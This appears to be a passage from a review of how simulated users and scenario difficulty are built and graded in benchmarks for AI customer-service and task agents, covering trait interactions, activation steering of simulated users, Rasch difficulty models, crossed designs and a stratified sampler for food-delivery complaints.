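GPT-4.1-mini seems to perform almost as well when users are only impatient or only send incomplete messages. Shim and colleagues also tested it with users who had two habits at once. If the habits acted independently, the drop in performance from a pair would be close to the sum of the two separate drops.

| Pair of behaviours | τ-bench: sum of separate losses | τ-bench: loss together | MultiWOZ: sum of separate losses | MultiWOZ: loss together |
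|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, incomplete messages | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Impatience, off-topic talk | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Off-topic talk, incomplete messages | 6.1 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Incomplete messages, impossible requests | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Impatience, impossible requests | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Off-topic talk, impossible requests | 9.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

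In five of the six pairs, on both benchmarks, the combination lowered performance more than the two habits did separately. The evidence for any single pair is weak, since the gap between 0.5 and 7.4 has a margin of error of about eight points, and every row uses the same cooperative baseline. But the pattern makes sense, because a user who sends fragments forces the agent to ask more questions, which gives an impatient user more time to lose their temper. An evaluator who tests one trait at a time could conclude that neither matters and miss their combined effect.

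A trait can also look harmless because the simulated user barely shows it. Shim and colleagues repeated the paired tests with a simpler simulated user that had the same behaviours described in its prompt but none of the extra modules. On MultiWOZ, impatience and incomplete messages together lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 93.5% to 92.4% with the simpler user, and from 92.7% to 80.1% with the modules. Nine human judges compared the two simulators across single and combined behaviours and found the one with modules more realistic about 70% of the time.

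### Changing the user from the inside

Another way to make a trait stick is to act on the model's internal activity. He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, did this for impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence. For each trait they took pairs of responses to the same prompt that differed only in how strongly they showed it. They ran both through the model, averaged its activity over all the words of each conversation and subtracted one average from the other. The mean difference over $n$ pairs is a direction for the trait, $v_T$:

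$$v_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{high}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{low}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_T$$

The second expression describes the step taken during a test. The program adds the direction to the model's activity $h$ at a chosen layer of the network, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A larger $\alpha$ gives a more impatient customer, and adding two directions gives one who is impatient and sceptical. Jeong and colleagues' "user" direction, described earlier, is based on the same kind of subtraction.

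He and colleagues compared this method, TraitBasis, with prompting and with two kinds of additional training. Its largest advantage over the next best method was 19.8%, for keeping a trait stable through a long conversation. The advantage was 10% for realism and only 2.5% for telling low from high intensity.

They then used TraitBasis to build τ-Trait, a version of τ-bench with these four traits and four subject areas: airline, retail, telecom and telehealth. Average performance fell by 2% to 30% across the agents they tested. On the airline and retail tasks, changing the user's trait lowered GPT-4o's performance by up to 35%, Kimi K2's by up to 46% and GLM-4.5's by up to 17%. These worst cases are compatible with the much smaller averages in Shim and colleagues' results, because a modest average can hide a large drop for one combination of agent and trait.

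The two studies give different impressions of impatience. It was one of the milder habits in Shim and colleagues' tests, but He and colleagues put it in their title. One likely reason is when the impatience starts. Shim and colleagues' impatient user behaves normally until something goes wrong, so an agent that works quickly may never trigger the anger. He and colleagues' steered user can be impatient from the first message, when the agent still needs the order number.

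### Experts and novices

A customer can be friendly and still not know what information the agent needs. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) wrote one template for an expert user and one for a non-expert, and used both with the same tasks. The expert understands the system and gives complete, precise answers, but only as much as each step requires. The non-expert is casual and vague, and is instructed to "NEVER provide COMPLETE instructions."

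These templates vary more than expertise. The non-expert template combines inexperience with reluctance to disclose information, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A real novice may well volunteer too much, because they don't know which details matter.

GPT-4.1 played both users, and a language model judged which of a task's subgoals the agent had achieved. Chong and colleagues calculated the proportion achieved and the progress per turn, which is that proportion divided by the number of turns the agent needed to reach it. For example, an agent that achieves every subgoal in four turns scores 0.25 for progress per turn.

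The larger of their main tests used eight attempts at each of 37 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of phone-assistant jobs such as setting reminders and sending messages. Averaged over six agents, the share of subgoals achieved fell only from 85% with expert users to 82% with non-experts. The best progress per turn in eight attempts fell about 15%, from 0.86 to 0.73. So non-experts mostly slowed the agents down. However, Jeong and colleagues found that simulated users tend to stay long after people would have left, so some real novices would give up during the extra turns.

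Averaging over six agents obscures a few large differences. On a small set of easy airline tasks, the agent built on Mistral Nemo achieved 87% of subgoals with experts and 49% with non-experts, while GPT-5 achieved 92% with both. The ranking of the agents sometimes changed too. On ToolSandbox, where agents had eight attempts at each task, GPT-4o-mini completed 89% of tasks at least once with experts, compared with 84% for Mistral Nemo. With non-experts, GPT-4o-mini completed 84% and Mistral Nemo 92%. There were only 37 tasks, so these gaps amount to two or three tasks and the reversal could be chance. This measure also counts a task as a success even if the agent failed seven of its eight attempts.

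### Personalities and profiles

AgentWorld's main test of personality was much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2 on five tasks, using simulated users with four personas (impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious). They ran 19 of the 20 combinations once each, and a language model judged each conversation. When asked to fetch a customer's latest transactions, the agent passed with the analytical and anxious personas and failed with the impatient and aggressive ones. The paper describes this as a pass rate of 50% against 100%, but it comes from four conversations.

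The researchers also reran each combination 16 times and checked whether the agent had completed the task. With the impatient user, the agent fetched the transactions in all 16 reruns, even though the judge had failed it in the original single run. Over the four tasks that all the personas tried, the agent succeeded in 64 of 64 conversations with the impatient user, 64 with the anxious one, 62 with the analytical one and 61 with the aggressive one. There were too few failures to rank the personas. The judge scored the quality of the conversation as well as the outcome, and personality seems to have affected quality more.

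Khedar and colleagues had far more data, with 49,331 conversations over 312 scenarios in their largest collection. In that collection, an agent achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with the "budget-conscious" profile and 67.0% with "tier-1", with the other six profiles in between. Every profile had at least 400 conversations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15.8-point gap.

Its cause is less certain. Each profile sets twelve behavioural traits at once, so nobody can tell which trait mattered most. The profiles at the top combine domain knowledge, digital literacy and willingness to follow procedure, while those at the bottom combine unclear requests, concern about cost and frequent corrections. Some profiles may also have had harder scenarios, since "Curious" scenarios are harder than ordinary bookings, according to the paper. A language model judged whether the agent had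 achieved the goal, and no human checked how realistic the users were.

### Which traits are costly more than once?

| Study | Agents | Largest difference between users |
|---|---|---|
| Shim and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and nano, Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 70B | 7 points of average success on τ-bench, 14 on MultiWOZ |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and others | Loss of up to 46% for one agent |
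| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Nemo and Large | 3 points of average progress on ToolSandbox, 15% less progress per turn |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 5 points of task completion, from three failures |
| Khedar and colleagues | Not named | 15.8 points of goal achievement |

These figures measure different things, so the sizes in the last column don't form a ranking. In most of the studies, though, agents have trouble with customers whose messages are hard to turn into a tool call because they are vague, incomplete or muddled. Examples include Shim and colleagues' incomplete messages, Chong and colleagues' non-expert, the PayPal profiles with unclear requests, and the confusion and incoherence traits in τ-Trait. The drop in scores ranges from almost nothing to more than ten points, apparently depending on whether the agent asks for what is missing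 or guesses, and on how easily it can find out what its tools require.

Off-topic talk had the largest and most consistent effect in Shim and colleagues' tests, but no other group tested it separately. The evidence on users' temper is the least settled. Impatience and aggression clearly change how conversations sound and how often agents apologise, but in two of the three studies that tested them directly, they had a modest effect on whether the agent completed the task.

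The agents in the table date from May 2024 to December 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent would achieve today. The effects of user differences may not shrink as models improve. GPT-4.1-mini was less affected than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, but on MultiWOZ, impossible requests lowered the larger Qwen3 model's score by 15 points and the smaller one's by only 1.

An agent's training can matter more than its size for how well it handles difficult users. Shim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative users. It then succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who made impossible requests. Adding uncooperative users to the training data raised the 61.2% to 85.7%. A list of user traits that lower an agent's success rate therefore needs to be retested whenever the agent changes.

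Personality may also matter less with people than it does in simulations. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of human participants, in situations such as hiring negotiations where the two sides' goals partly conflict. In the simulations, the user's agreeableness and extraversion had about as much influence as the AI system's attributes, but with people the system's attributes mattered much more, especially how openly it showed its reasoning. Negotiating is a different task from exchanging boots, but the result is a reason not to assume that personality effects are the same size in real users as in simulated ones.

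### Labels and behaviour

None of the traits above that make agents do worse is a demographic group, but people from different groups also get different results, as the dialect gap in Seshadri and colleagues' study showed. An evaluator might therefore add age, country or ethnicity to each persona. Whether this helps depends on how the label changes the conversation.

A text-based agent knows a customer only through messages and account data. Suppose that only one behaviour $b$ affects its success. Its success rate with a group $g$ is then

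$$P(\text{success} \mid g) = \sum_b P(b \mid g)\, p_b$$

where $P(b \mid g)$ is how common the behaviour is in the group and $p_b$ is the success rate with users who behave that way. In an invented example, an agent succeeds with 80% of customers who write full sentences and 50% of those who write fragments. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B write fragments, the agent succeeds with 74% of A and 62% of B. Now suppose a simulated user has the label "group B" but, like most language models, writes in full sentences. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the test shows no disadvantage for group B at all.

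The PayPal scheme sets demographics separately from behaviour, and each demographic category adds its own guidance to the prompt. A simulated user in India, for example, uses rupees and may mention local payment methods. But Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance doesn't adjust how people from different places conduct a conversation. Adding such adjustments by hand would risk building stereotypes into the test. It is safer to measure how common each behaviour is among real members of a demographic group, and to test the agent on those behaviours. Demographic labels are still useful for testing whether the agent treats two customers differently when they write exactly the same messages under different names.

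It may be wrong to treat even behavioural traits as fixed for each person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) separated differences between people from changes within the same person, and found that 74% of the variance was within people. Someone who is patient when buying boots may be curt about a missed flight. The conversation is therefore a better unit than the customer for a test population. The shoe shop needs to know what fraction of its conversations involve somebody impatient, which may be quite different from the fraction of its customers who are impatient by nature.

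## What makes a scenario difficult, and can that be separated from a difficult user?

To fill a stratum such as "uncooperative user, hard scenario", an evaluator has to grade the difficulty of scenarios as well as users. Some evaluators use features known in advance, such as the number of steps. Others run several existing models and count how often they succeed, or fit a statistical model to past results to estimate each scenario's difficulty. Any of these grades can partly reflect how difficult the user was, and then nobody can tell whether the scenario or the user caused a failure.

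### Features fixed in advance

The shoe shop can grade its scenarios before any agent attempts them. Exchanging one pair of boots takes a lookup and one change. Ana's request is harder because she has two recent orders and the policy allows only one exchange per order. A refund request after the deadline is hard in another way, because the rules forbid the refund and the agent has to refuse.

Grades like these don't depend on any agent, so they stay the same as agents improve. But somebody still has to check that the chosen features make scenarios harder. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow such a check. MobileGym is a simulated phone for testing agents that operate apps. It has no simulated user, so its results concern only the tasks. Its designers labelled 256 test tasks by structure: a single action, a chain of actions, a "deep dive" through several screens,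 or a transfer of information between apps. The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.8% on single actions, 76.8% on chains, 43.4% on deep dives and 33.0% on transfers. The other eight agents' scores fell in the same order.

Another label, for whether a task called for an action, information or both, did not predict difficulty. Tasks that called for both were the easiest for Qwen3.6-Plus and the hardest for Step-GUI-4B.

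Vague requests are hard to classify. "Boots don't fit" is vague only because the curt Ana wrote it, and the forthcoming Ana would describe the same problem in more detail. If the evaluator writes the vagueness into the scenario, every persona becomes vague, and a "hard scenario" is partly just one with an unforthcoming user. A workable rule is to ask whether the customer knows the missing detail. The vagueness belongs to the persona if Ana knows her size but doesn't mention it, and to the scenario if she doesn't know what size she needs, because then no persona could supply it.

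*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) separates the scenario from the user in a similar way. Its method leaves a task's data, goal and success criteria unchanged and adds a persona that specifies only how the user communicates, such as tone, pacing and how much to disclose. The tests use ten personas for each task.

### Levels set by reference models

MobileGym also has four difficulty levels based on results. Eight reference models attempted the 256 tasks. For each task, Wu and colleagues averaged the models' success rates and their progress, which is the fraction of subtasks completed. They then applied these rules from the top down:

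| Level | Average success | Average progress | Tasks | Mean success within the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, easy | At least 75% | At least 75% | 20 | 88.3% |
| L2, moderate | At least 25% | At least 50% | 73 | 47.0% |
| L3, hard | Above 0% | At least 25% | 83 | 22.7% |
| L4, very hard | Any other task | Any other task | 80 | 5.0% |

A task with 37.5% average success and 60% average progress is therefore moderate. With 45% progress it would be hard.

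The levels depend heavily on the choice of models. Five of the eight were small open models that solved only 13% to 20% of tasks overall. If all three large models solve a task and all five small ones fail, average success is 37.5%, so the task can't rank as easy. That helps explain why one of the large models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, solved 93.2% of the "moderate" tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested this sensitivity by recalculating the levels with only four of the eight models. The numbers of tasks in the four levels changed from 20, 73, 83 and 80 to 25, 99, 58 and 74, so at least 31 tasks moved to another level. Gemini's success rate on "very hard" tasks fell from 21.9% to 12.2%, although neither the agent nor any task had changed. Gemini was still the only agent to solve more than a tenth of these tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the levels as diagnostic, not as intrinsic properties of the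 tasks.

Difficulty levels also become outdated as agents improve. Two of the nine agents already solve every easy task, so those tasks can't measure their further progress. Just ten training steps on separate MobileGym tasks raised a small Qwen model's success on moderate tasks from 12.3% to 37.7%. If an evaluator recalculates the levels with newer models, tasks will move to easier levels, and later scores on "hard" tasks will cover a different set. Freezing the levels keeps scores comparable, but eventually most agents will find the "hard" tasks easy.

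The difficulty levels are also circular, because eight of the nine agents in MobileGym's results helped set them. Suppose each of these eight reference models attempts a task once, and one of the seven other than the tested agent solves it. If the tested agent also solves it, average success is 25% and the task can be moderate. If it fails, the average is 12.5% and the task is at least hard. The task therefore raises the agent's moderate score if it succeeds but would lower its hard score if it fails, which makes the gap between the two levels look wider than it is.

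This circularity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Wu and colleagues kept one agent, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, out of the calibration, and its success rate still fell from 71.2% on the easy level to 12.3%, 0.6% and 0.3% on the others. Calculating each agent's levels from the other agents' results would remove the circularity. The six levels in Seshadri and colleagues' study were also circular, since they were based on GPT-4o's results and GPT-4o was then the agent that people talked to. GPT-4o also simulated the user when those levels were set, so they reflect how difficult each scenario was with that particular user.

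### Difficulty as an estimated number

An average success rate treats a failure by a weak model and a failure by a strong one as equal evidence. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue for a method from educational testing that takes the difference into account. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each scenario a difficulty $b$ on the same scale:

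$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When an agent's ability equals a scenario's difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose the shoe shop has an old scenario that an agent with ability 0 solved in half its attempts, and a new one that a later agent with ability 2 also solved in half. The success rates are the same, but the scenarios' difficulties are 0 and 2. For a third agent with ability 1, the model predicts a success rate of 73% on the old scenario and 27% on the new one.

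The Rasch model improves less on simple averages when every AI model attempts every scenario equally often, because it then ranks the scenarios in the same order as their success rates. It changes the ranking only when different AI models attempted different scenarios, which is usual for a company that keeps adding scenarios and replacing its agent.

Sun and colleagues also show how to add a scenario without recalculating the existing abilities and difficulties. They keep the known abilities fixed, run those agents on the new scenario, and choose the difficulty that best fits the results. If an agent with ability 1 succeeds 27 times in 100, the difficulty is about 2. A newer agent can then get a higher ability while old scenarios keep their difficulties. This limits drift as long as the new agent attempts enough of the old scenarios to place it on the same scale.

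*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to 287 past runs of a company's data-analysis agent on a 519-question benchmark, mainly to choose a smaller set of questions. The paper reports that the chosen questions also worked, without refitting, for five other families of agents, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty belongs to the questions rather than to the one evolving agent that produced all the runs.

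Describing each scenario's difficulty with one number still assumes that the same scenarios are hard for all agents. An agent might be good at searching a database and poor at refusing a refund, and a single ability score can't represent both. When She and Lin chose questions one at a time, a model that gave each run several abilities predicted the full score more accurately than the Rasch model, which gives each run only one.

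### When each persona has its own tasks

All of these methods can grade scenarios, but a fair grade doesn't help if difficult users happen to get the difficult scenarios. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs each of 100 programming tasks with one simulated user, such as a student who needs explanations or a shop owner who can't install software. An agent passes only if its code works and it meets the persona's extra requirements.

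GPT-6 Luna passed 19 of the 100 tasks, and its pass rate ranged from 75% with founders to zero with designers and shop owners. However, the tasks came from five older benchmarks of very different difficulty. Luna passed 9 of 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro but only 2 of 28 from DeepSWE. The expected rate in this table is the pass rate Luna would have with each persona if only the source of the tasks mattered. It is the average of Luna's pass rates on the five benchmarks, weighted by how many of the persona's tasks came from each.

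| Persona | Passes | Pass rate | Expected from task sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 3 of 4 | 75% | 33% |
| First-time contributor | 3 of 19 | 16% | 22% |
| Manager | 2 of 18 | 11% | 9% |
| Student | 2 of 20 | 10% | 21% |
| Designer | 0 of 10 | 0% | 11% |
| Shop owner | 0 of 5 | 0% | 15% |

The low pass rate that makes managers look like very difficult users is about what their task sources alone would predict. Thirteen of their 18 tasks came from DeepSWE, whereas founders had none from it. This comparison is rough because each persona's own results are included in the source averages, and tasks from the same source differ in difficulty. The groups are too small for a better adjustment. For founders, three of four attempts passed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the pass rate.

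Wang and colleagues warn that the tasks differ across personas, and they separate the two parts of the pass mark, which are meeting the user's extra requirements and writing code that passes the checks. With designers, Luna met the extra requirements in four of the five graded cases, but its code failed in all nine valid checks, so the difficulty was mostly in the programming. The task can also matter a lot when the kind of user stays the same. With first-time contributors, Luna met the extra requirements in all six graded SWE-bench Pro cases but in none of the seven from DeepSWE.

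Wang and colleagues also ran the same 100 tasks with a neutral user, and Luna's pass rate rose from 19% to 45%. This comparison holds the tasks fixed, but it removes the extra requirements along with the persona. When constructing the tasks, they looked for ones that Luna passed in their original form and failed with a persona added, so the gap is probably larger for Luna than it would be on randomly chosen tasks. Luna also simulated the users and acted as the judge, which makes its results a poor basis for ranking personas.

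### Crossing users with scenarios

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every persona meets every scenario. An extended Rasch model shows why this matters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study judgments of hate speech, with separate terms for how hateful a comment is, how demanding each survey question is and how severe each rater is. The same form suits an agent test if the terms represent the agent $a$, the scenario $s$ and the user $u$:

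$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_a - b_s - c_u$$

Here $c_u$ is the user's difficulty. Suppose founders get only their own four tasks and no other users get those tasks. Adding 1 to the difficulty of those tasks and subtracting 1 from the difficulty of founders leaves every predicted success rate the same, so even thousands of repeats wouldn't show which set of difficulties is right. If founders also get other users' tasks, the same change alters the predictions for those tasks, and the data can rule it out.

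A crossed design can also show whether scenario difficulty and user difficulty can be treated as additive. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the raters or questions, and they found that language models applied a much higher bar than people to questions about violence and genocide. In an agent test, a poor fit might mean that a user's impatience hurts the agent's performance only when the agent has many questions to ask.

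Changes in percentage points can suggest such an interaction even when the model has none. For example, an agent might have ability 1, a cooperative user difficulty 0 and an uncooperative user difficulty 1. Switching from the cooperative user to the uncooperative one lowers the success rate from 73% to 50% in a scenario of difficulty 0, and from 27% to 12% in a scenario of difficulty 2. The uncooperative user adds the same difficulty in both scenarios, but the loss is 23 points in the first and 15 in the second because the second success rate started closer to zero.

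*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 74 web-browser tasks with five versions of the request: the original wording and versions from a domain expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user working to a deadline. A language model playing the user rewrote the request and answered the agent's questions. Nine agents attempted all 370 combinations.

On average, the agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements with the original wording, compared with 50.4% for experts, 44.5% for practical users, 41.4% for young adults and 40.2% for older adults. Since all groups asked for the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cannot explain these gaps. Every agent did worse with every group than with the original wording, but the size of the drop varied. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the best agents with the original requests (73.4%) but ranked seventh of nine with older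 adults (36.0%).

Even here, the personas changed what users asked for as well as how they asked. A request could leave out a requirement or add a new one, such as confirming a price with the user before sending an offer. The scoring followed the original task, so an agent that stopped to wait for confirmation, as the user wanted, could fail. Such stops accounted for 11.2% of the cases in which an agent lost points. In 59.9%, the agent tried to do what the user had asked and got it wrong.

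The crossing is also incomplete, because each persona is paired only with tasks in its own subject area. Li and colleagues created 44 personas, one for each group in each of 11 areas. This allows a fair comparison of the groups, but not of individual personas from different areas. If agents do worse with the older adult who books travel than with the one who orders food, the cause could be either the persona or the travel tasks.

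Crossing fewer users and scenarios can be enough to answer a narrow question. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) ran the same programming tasks with a neutral user and with an "Expert Nitpicker" who reveals detailed demands over many rounds. Four of the five agents solved fewer tasks with the nitpicker, and sessions became 30% to 50% longer. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of the nitpicker's habits.

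### What a fraction of the cells gives up

The number of conversations grows quickly in a fully crossed design. Combining τ-bench's 165 tasks with ten users and running each combination four times takes 6,600 conversations per agent. A fractional design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each level of one factor is still paired with each level of the others.

Suppose an evaluator wants to vary cooperativeness, expertise and scenario difficulty, with two levels of each. That gives eight combinations, and these four together have the required balance. The success rates are invented.

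| Cooperativeness | Scenario | Expertise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Easy | Expert | 90% |
| Cooperative | Hard | Novice | 40% |
| Uncooperative | Easy | Novice | 80% |
| Uncooperative | Hard | Expert | 70% |

Cooperativeness has no effect in this example, yet the agent averages 65% with cooperative users and 75% with uncooperative ones. A hard scenario lowers the score by 20 points, a novice user lowers it by 10, and combining the two lowers it by a further 20. The only row with a novice in a hard scenario has a cooperative user, so the extra loss looks like an effect of cooperativeness. If all eight combinations were tested, the agent would average 70% with both cooperative and uncooperative users.

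The half design therefore works only if factors interact very little or not at all. Shim and colleagues' results suggest this may not hold, because most of their pairs of bad habits did more damage together than the separate losses would suggest. An evaluator who can't run every cell could run all the combinations of the two factors most likely to interact and only some of the rest. Another option is to give each scenario a few randomly chosen users. If scenarios share enough users, the additive model can still estimate average difficulties, but it can't give a reliable success rate for a particular user in a particular scenario.

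### Sampling from joint cells

Making half the users uncooperative and half the scenarios hard does not determine how many uncooperative users get hard scenarios. In this invented example, the first row gives an agent's success rates for the four combinations of user cooperativeness and scenario difficulty. The three tests below it each have 100 conversations, with exactly 50 uncooperative users and 50 hard scenarios.

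| | Cooperative, easy | Cooperative, hard | Uncooperative, easy | Uncooperative, hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 75% | 70% | 30% | |
| Test A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Test B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 72.5% |
| Test C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 67.5% |

The same agent gets three different scores from tests that look identically balanced. In test A, the agent also scores 65 points lower with uncooperative users, but those users all have hard scenarios, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the users and how much from the scenarios. Only test C has conversations in every joint cell, meaning every combination of the properties.

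Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, sampled from joint cells for agents that use the command line. They started with tasks a model could solve and changed something in the environment without telling the agent. In one case, they stored log files in a different text encoding, so the usual search found nothing. They then rated each pair of original and changed tasks as low, medium or high on four properties: the difficulty of the original task, the difficulty the change added, how likely such a change is in practice, and how faithfully the test reproduces it. They also labelled each pair by the type of change.

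They measured added difficulty as the fraction of the original success rate that the change removed. The added difficulty is 0.5 whether success falls from 80% to 40% or from 20% to 10%. A change to an already hard task can therefore still count as adding a lot of difficulty.

Singh and colleagues sampled from combinations of all five labels "rather than balancing each tag separately". Separate balancing could have produced a test much like test A, in which the changes that caused the most trouble were also the most contrived. A sceptic could then blame the agents' failures on unrealistic tests. The labels are still circular, because GPT-5.4-mini helped to set the difficulty levels and was also one of the seven agents tested. The researchers also kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5, another of the seven, solved it at least once in eight attempts.

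The number of joint cells also grows quickly with each added property. Four properties with three levels each make 81 combinations, before counting the type of change. The three final test sets have 140, 118 and 87 pairs, so the average cell has fewer than two pairs. Many cells must be empty, because only 10 of the 345 pairs scored low for likelihood and one scored low for faithfulness. The researchers could sample only from the changes their system had generated, which rarely included unrealistic ones.

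## How does a stratified sampler assemble a test set, step by step?

An evaluator who creates both the users and their problems can produce any combination of their properties, but needs rules for drawing each property in turn. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, has published such rules in an appendix to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents InteractCS-RL, a method for training customer-service agents on conversations with simulated users, and Meituan uses the rules to draw those users for both training and testing.

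### Complaints about cold food

The scenarios are disputes over meals that arrived late, damaged, cold or incomplete. The agent sees the order details and any messages from the courier. It can talk to the customer and issue one voucher per conversation, but it can't give refunds or send replacements. To stay within a set budget, it should issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

The simulated customer rates its own satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end. Unlike τ-bench, the test has no correct database state to check. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer in the tests, so it is both user and grader.

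### From chat logs to profiles

Gao and colleagues start with anonymised logs of real customer-service chats. A language model scores the customer's cooperativeness in each log and quotes a line from it as evidence.

| Level | Category | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highly cooperative | Volunteers details, polite, patient |
| 4 | Cooperative | Follows procedure, neutral tone |
| 3 | Moderate | Cooperates when guided, cold tone |
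| 2 | Uncooperative | Impatient, emotional, gives the minimum |
| 1 | Highly uncooperative | Hostile, threatening, refuses to cooperate |

A second prompt turns the log into a profile of the customer's communication style, disclosure, problem-solving approach and temper. The resulting bank has 43 profiles, so a test with 80 customers uses each about twice on average. Any further variety has to come from the orders and the randomness of the model playing the customer.

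The scoring prompt includes an instruction to use the whole scale, which may push the model towards 1s and 5s for customers who deserve a 2 or a 4. Each score also reflects how the customer behaved towards one particular member of staff. A customer who turned hostile after three useless replies gets a low score, although a better agent might never have provoked them.

The sampler also needs to know what each customer wants. It has four types of demand:

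| Demand type | Wants | Will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid Pursuit | A full refund | Nothing else |
| Preference-learning | Preferably a refund | Alternatives, after negotiation |
| Incentive-open | Some compensation | Any form, if the amount is right |
| Feedback-oriented | Acknowledgement | Compensation is optional |

A language model also classifies customers' demands from the logs, based first on whether staff gave a refund, a coupon or nothing, and then on how the customer reacted. This is an indirect measure of what customers wanted. A customer who immediately got a refund counts as a refund case even if they would have accepted a coupon.

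Demand is part of the scenario, and cooperativeness is part of the persona.

### Drawing one customer by hand

The sampler first chooses a difficulty class, Easy or Hard. The class determines the probability of each cooperativeness level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.95 |

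Suppose the class is Hard. To draw a level, the sampler lays the five probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. Level 1 runs from 0 to 0.10, level 2 from 0.10 to 0.40, level 3 from 0.40 to 0.65, and so on. A random number of 0.37 falls in level 2, so this customer is uncooperative.

The program then picks a profile from those at level 2. In this invented draw, it picks somebody who writes single lines, won't send photos and treats every follow-up question as stalling. Next, it picks a demand based on the customer's class. Easy customers are Incentive-open or Feedback-oriented, and Hard customers mostly have Rigid Pursuit. The customer in this example will accept only a full refund.

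The program draws the order details last: the type of food problem, an order value between $5 and $50, the state of the delivery and packaging, the customer's history, and the rules on compensation. It might draw an $18 order of cold noodles that arrived 20 minutes late with the seal intact, for a first-time customer who qualifies for a voucher. The program then combines all this into instructions for the simulated customer. The agent sees the order but not the profile or the demand.

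The agent now faces a customer who insists on a refund that the agent has no power to give. This resembles the impossible requests in Shim and colleagues' tests. In the Easy class, the same random number would have given a level 3 customer, who would have settled for a voucher or an apology.

### Why Easy and Hard contain nearly the same people

The mean cooperativeness level differs by only 0.15 between the two classes. In the Hard class, the probabilities of levels 3 and 4 are each 0.05 lower than in the other class, and the probability of level 2 is 0.10 higher. In a test with 80 customers, that difference amounts to eight customers. The shares of the most hostile and the most helpful customers are the same in both classes.

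The customers' demands, however, change almost completely between the two settings. The paper's main text describes the settings as different mixes of cooperativeness levels, but according to the appendix, the demands differ more than the cooperativeness levels do.

GPT-4.1's average satisfaction score is 2.12 on Easy and 1.91 on Hard. Write $m_c$ for its average score with customers at level $c$. If these averages were the same in both classes, so that only the level shares differed, the gap would be

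$$S_{\text{Easy}} - S_{\text{Hard}} = 0.1\left(\frac{m_3+m_4}{2} - m_2\right)$$

A gap of 0.21 would then require customers at levels 3 and 4 to give scores 2.1 points higher, on average, than those at level 2, which is more than half the range of the scale. It is also incompatible with the other numbers, because even if every customer at level 2 gave the lowest score of 1, levels 3 and 4 would have to average 3.1, and the Hard score would be at least 2.05 whatever scores the other customers gave. A more plausible guess is that each extra level of cooperativeness adds half a point of satisfaction, in which case the level shares would produce a gap of less than 0.08.

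Most of the 0.21 must therefore come from the demands or from chance. Gao and colleagues ran each test of 80 customers three times, and the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's score across runs was 0.08 on Easy and 0.19 on Hard. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.2 to 0.6, so we can't conclude from GPT-4.1's results alone that Hard is harder.

The other agents' results make this more likely. Nine of the ten agents scored higher on Easy, and the average difference across all ten was 0.15 points. But if every agent met the same 80 customers in each class, an unusually mild set of Easy customers would have raised all their scores, and repeating the runs with those customers wouldn't reveal the problem.

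The gap is oddly small, given that Hard customers mostly want something the agent can't provide. GPT-4.1 issued vouchers in about 70% of conversations in both classes, although Rigid Pursuit customers have instructions to reject them. Either the agent gave vouchers to customers who didn't want them, or the simulated customers gave in more easily than their instructions allowed. The published averages don't show which happened, but the second would mean that the Hard test was easier than intended.

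### Hostile customers and refunds

Gao and colleagues say they match personas to demands in line with real data, and highly uncooperative customers mostly get Rigid Pursuit. People who are furious about a ruined dinner probably insist on a refund more often than people who are calm about it, so if the sampler paired personas and demands at random, the test would contain too many furious customers who only want to leave feedback.

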